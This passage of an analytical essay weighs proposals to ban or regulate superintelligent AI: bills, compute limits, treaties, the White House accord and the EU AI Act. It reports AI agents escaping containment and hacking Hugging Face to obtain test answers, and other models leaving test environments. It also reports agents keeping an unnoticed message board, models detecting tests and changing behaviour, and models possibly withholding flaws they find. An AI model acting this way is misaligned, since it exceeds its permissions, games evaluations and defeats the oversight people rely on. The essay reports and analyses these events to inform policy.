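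The sponsors' case against company promises resembles Bilge's. In its announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office lists earlier statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would stop if their safeguards fell behind, and says none has taken meaningful steps to back them up. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar says that relying on voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry".

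The bill would direct the American government to seek international agreements, but its domestic pause would not depend on them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to this. By Leahy and Alfour's reasoning, the objection has some merit. They would accept a country giving up superintelligence alone, which is all the permanent ban covers, but the pause would hold back useful precursors in America while Chinese companies kept developing them.

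### Defining something that does not exist yet

Many countries ban human cloning, although nobody has cloned a human being. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, is therefore wrong about the law in its subtitle, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." The more serious difficulty is practical. A rule against superintelligence has to stop a developer before the system exists, so officials must predict what a training run will produce, which developers themselves often cannot do.

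What a ban covers depends on how it defines superintelligence. In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching people is a much lower bar than outsmarting humanity, which is how Leahy and Alfour define superintelligence. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, the usual term for AI that equals human reasoning. If he was right, the permanent ban could cover a product already on sale.

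The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the capacity to deceive humans. Current chatbots can write a convincing lie when asked, so a regulator would have to interpret that phrase narrowly to avoid banning them.

A definition based on harm excludes ordinary chatbots but may take effect too late. In an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill described by ControlAI (2026), a member of its coalition defines superintelligent AI as systems able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A regulator can be sure a system meets this test only once it has become dangerous, so ControlAI's own plan does not rely on a definition alone.

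The conditions for ending a ban have a similar problem. According to Marketing AI Institute, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. If nobody can, the Statement's first condition makes the prohibition permanent. Bengio's answer would be to work out scientifically how to design systems that cannot harm people, and researchers could study this on weaker models. But results from weaker models may not hold for a much stronger one, and the Statement does not say how much evidence would be enough. Ball's objection applies less to Miotti, who does not promise that the ban will end.

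### How computing limits would work

Most ban proposals use computing power as a stand-in for capability, because inspectors can measure it before training starts. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a detailed draft agreement based on this approach. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only under monitoring. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and open it to inspection.

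An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, so 16 of them running at full capacity would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. Breaking the main prohibition with one unregistered cluster just below the limit would therefore be very slow. Ten such clusters working together would need only about ten weeks, so inspectors would also have to track where chips go. MIRI's prohibition starts at a tenth of the computing power for which ControlAI's brief would only require a licence.

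A fixed limit on training computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that would have required 243 times as much computation at the start. To hold capability steady, the limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in three days. MIRI's draft therefore also prohibits research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. MIRI expects the halt to last perhaps for decades.

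Better algorithms are also a problem for Miotti's case. He argues that governments must act now because the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor within a few years. If he is right, governments have good reason to hurry, but a ban that relies on watching chips and data centres would then become unenforceable unless it also slowed research on algorithms and chips.

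### Cheating, power and lost benefits

Whether states would keep such an agreement depends partly on what they believe about superintelligence. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the danger of superintelligence, says that a government that understood the threat would want to join a ban and help enforce it. President Trump evidently does not see it that way. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and he has dismissed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A state that expects to win the race has a motive to refuse a treaty, or to cheat on it after signing.

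Miotti relies more on detection. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to make them. Large data centres use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Such images can reveal an undeclared site but not what its owner is training, so inspectors would still need access to the chips or the building.

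Existing treaties offer only partial precedents. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposal, cites the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The speaker cautions that states have done similar things only "to some extent". The non-proliferation treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and gave other states access to nuclear energy in return for not acquiring them, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to bind the leading powers too.

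Stopping cheating requires enforcement, and *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that enforcing a global moratorium would need a world government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. ControlAI and MIRI instead propose agreements between states, backed by sanctions and inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way without a world government. The objection becomes stronger as the computing limits fall, because policing small clusters and deciding what research is allowed are much more intrusive than inspecting a few hundred large data centres. Leahy and Alfour reply that superintelligence would itself concentrate power, since AI companies or their systems could use it to overthrow governments. Whether a ban is the lesser danger depends on how long inspecting only large sites is enough to enforce it.

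Others object that a ban would delay or forfeit the benefits of superintelligence. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that never developing it would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In this view, even a temporary pause could become permanent, because AI progress depends on investment that would be hard to restart once investors lost confidence. ControlAI answers that its ban leaves useful AI alone, and systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, have helped biology without being superintelligent. How much useful AI the ban would spare depends on how broadly governments apply the controls on precursors.

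About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would end all death as soon as it arrived. A 20-year delay would then mean about 1.2 billion more deaths, or roughly 15% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 15 percentage points. The required reduction is smaller if superintelligence would prevent fewer deaths, and smaller still if future generations count. But if rivals evaded a ban, it might delay the benefits without reducing the risk.

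## Escaped AI agents, company pauses and the White House accord, August–December 2026

On 20 August 2026, Bilge and Miotti published *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, which is better evidence of Bilge's reasoning than ControlAI's unsigned posts. It argues against an idea behind most company policies since 2023, that a developer can test a model and hold it back if the results are bad.

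In July, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and OpenAI took several days to notice, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*.

### Why testing before release may come too late

To test a model, a developer has to run it. Current models carry out tasks as agents by operating a computer, so a meaningful test has to give them access to one. A strong enough model could therefore do damage during the test meant to establish whether it is safe. The Hugging Face attack is an example, since OpenAI was testing some of the agents involved. Other companies have had similar trouble. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models left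 test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has also disclosed an incident.

Better containment would reduce this danger, but the Center for AI Safety thinks robust containment will probably take years, while AI capabilities advance much faster than computer security. Still, the argument shows only that testing has risks, and a developer would usually take a bigger risk by releasing the same model untested.

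OpenAI staff revealed in August at the Black Hat security conference that many of the agents were still in training. This is a more serious problem for the usual policies, because pre-release checks happen only after training has finished. The commentator thezvi notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board, and that the company discovered this only after the attack.

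Bilge and Miotti also argue that test results are unreliable. Models increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour in response. And tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability or tendency, but not that it lacks one.

That last claim is right about proof, but a good result can still lower the probability that a model is dangerous. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 of those and never fails a safe model. Then 910 models pass, of which 10 are dangerous, so the chance that a passing model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 1.1%. Now suppose half of the 90 recognise the test and behave well. The test catches only 45, and 55 of the 955 models that pass are dangerous, or about 5.8%, so the test is still useful, but much less so. In practice nobody knows how many dangerous models a test would miss, and when the danger is extinction, even 1.1% is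 far too high.

Bilge and Miotti call the agents "rogue", a word that Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) criticises as an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Their argument about testing doesn't depend on the word, or on what the agents wanted, if anything, because the agents did harm that nobody had asked for and OpenAI failed to notice in time.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

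OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for judging whether a model had reached one of the danger levels in the company's Preparedness Framework. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team, citing "multiple people familiar with the move" who said the company had transferred senior researchers to other teams. OpenAI denied dismantling it. Bilge and Miotti report the denial, but say the episode reminds them of how OpenAI treated its Superalignment team.

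The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a company can move a team's members to other groups and still say their work continues. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the people doing that work still have the authority to stop a project. Bilge and Miotti write that OpenAI is unprepared with or without the team.

OpenAI had announced shortly before that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the framework's highest level, in its model Astra. Bilge and Miotti point out that the framework requires OpenAI to halt development if it builds a model with such capabilities. But OpenAI had said only that Astra might have them, and it released the model in September. If a company must stop only once it has established that a model is dangerous, it can continue when testing leaves the question open.

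### What OpenAI's pauses show

The strongest evidence against Bilge's view of the companies is that OpenAI did stop some of its work. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. No law required either pause. Both count against the strongest form of the race argument, that competition prevents any company from stopping alone.

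Bilge and Miotti say OpenAI paused in August because carrying on was too risky for the company. Some of its models had escaped during training, so further training under the same security could have led to another attack. If Bilge and Miotti are right, the pause was in OpenAI's own interest and required no special restraint. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the company now faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. A second attack would have made its position worse.

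An accident gives a company a reason to stop that its competitors can see and its investors can understand, whereas beforehand it has only warnings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside safety warnings from staff months before the attacks. According to Duball, executives called for faster testing in company emails seen by the newspaper, and the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks.

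OpenAI was also slow to tell the public. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, date the first escapes to May and OpenAI's first real account of them to the end of July. They say outsiders learned in August that the situation was much worse than OpenAI had implied. They campaign against building superintelligence, so their description of the account as only "kinda-sorta" honest is hostile, but the dates show the delay regardless of their views.

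The September pause is better evidence of restraint than the August one, because the event OpenAI describes was less serious than a break-in at another company, yet OpenAI stopped more of its work. Anthropic's voluntary delay of a training run in November also suggests that companies will sometimes slow down without being ordered to. But OpenAI's two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, so they show little about whether it would stop for years, which it might have to do if nobody had learned how to control superintelligence.

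OpenAI's new controls address some of Bilge and Miotti's points. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But someone has to notice a problem before giving that order, and the agents' message board had gone unnoticed for months. Using models to test the containment could also leave problems unnoticed, because a model might not report every flaw it finds.

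OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. It has introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. These improve on a rule that stops a model only if testers find danger, because the company has to argue that the system is safe before going ahead. But OpenAI still decides whether its own argument is good enough, and it can change the rules.

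### METR's review of Anthropic

Published Risk Reports are Anthropic's main substitute for its old duty to pause, so their quality is a good test of voluntary disclosure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) was low in July 2026. METR's best guess, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), was that Anthropic was right.

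METR mainly credited the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. The reassurance therefore weakens as the models improve, unless the safeguards improve too. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Although METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, its criticism is close to Bilge and Miotti's point about testing.

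The review is also some evidence in favour of voluntary openness, since Anthropic gave METR material it had withheld from the public, and METR was free to publish harsh criticism. But that material led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view, and they have no right to see the withheld material.

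### The White House accord

By September the AI companies themselves were asking for restraint. In his essay calling for slower progress, Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek cooperation from authoritarian ones (Cheng 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). Within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that development should slow, according to Martin in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin doubted this would be enough, partly because of race dynamics and partly because of money. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown.

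On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 pledges, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company. The accord's title is misleading. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the accord does not single out systems that would outperform humans.

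Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies developing frontier models should set up:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
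- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. As written, the accord goes further than the 2023 pledges, which concentrated on testing before release, because its controls also apply during training. Its external audit is stricter than Anthropic's own policy, which requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. The accord includes something like Amodei's outside evaluators, but it doesn't limit the rate of progress or set a point at which a company must stop.

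The auditor reports to the company's board. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, notes that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the companies are free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Even a fully independent auditor can miss the main danger if the company has asked it to examine something else.

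According to Duball, Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nobody announced any means of enforcing it. A company that breaks its word would probably face bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models, and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The models are complex, but that would hinder the accord's external auditors as much as a government inspector.

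There is a reasonable case for the accord. Congress is at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made its earlier AI proposals obsolete. An agreement among companies can take effect sooner than a law, and because the leading American developers all signed, none has to adopt the controls alone. Zuckerberg and Amodei called the accord a start, and its text leaves room for later legislation. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied. Basu quotes him as saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

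The board committees may also have some legal effect, even though the commitments are voluntary. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who ignore clear warnings about a risk central to the business. If a committee receives an alarming audit and does nothing, shareholders can use that as evidence. This gives directors a reason to act, but mainly to protect the company, and shareholders can sue only after the harm has happened.

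News reports on the accord don't quote Bilge or ControlAI. *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of ControlAI's campaign, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The accord contains no such ban. Bilge and Miotti's August article also implies an objection to the audits. An auditor may be able to confirm that a company ran its tests properly, but that wouldn't show that the tests could detect every serious danger.

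### Binding rules short of a ban

Many critics of the accord want regulation but not necessarily a ban. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race dynamics, as Duball reports.

The European Union already has binding rules. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the same threshold at which ControlAI's brief would require a licence. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according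 to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. That is a twentieth of the $30 billion OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in September, so a company that expected a large advantage from breaking the rules might accept the fine. Losing the European market would be a heavier penalty, but a company could still train a model elsewhere and use it only internally, for example to speed up its own research.

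It is disputed whether the Act covers the summer's escapes. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) says that some lawyers think this exempts the companies' tests. The exclusion may apply only in part, because the Hugging Face attack, according to the Center for AI Safety, involved both OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. The Commission might be able to act over GPT-5.6 Sol but not over the stronger model, which was probably more dangerous. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

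A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act covers more of the development process. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, as they did under the Seoul commitments, although the Commission can now question how they carry out their legal duties.

Two American bills would deal with unreleased models more directly. The Frontier Act would let the government suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their systems. Neither is law, and Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety.

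Rules like these would answer much of Bilge's objection to self-governance without a ban. A company cannot rewrite a law when its rivals pull ahead, and a regulator can demand evidence that the company would prefer to keep private. A law with high enough penalties would also reduce the pressure on companies to race, if it covered training and internal use.

Binding rules do much less to address the limits of testing. A government inspector with the same tests as the company can't prove that a dangerous ability is absent either, and under the Frontier Act officials would have to decide that a catastrophe was imminent before they could step in. Legislators could avoid this by making developers prove that a system is safe before training it. That requirement might be a demanding but workable licence for ordinary models, but it would probably be a ban in practice for superintelligence, like the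 conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence.
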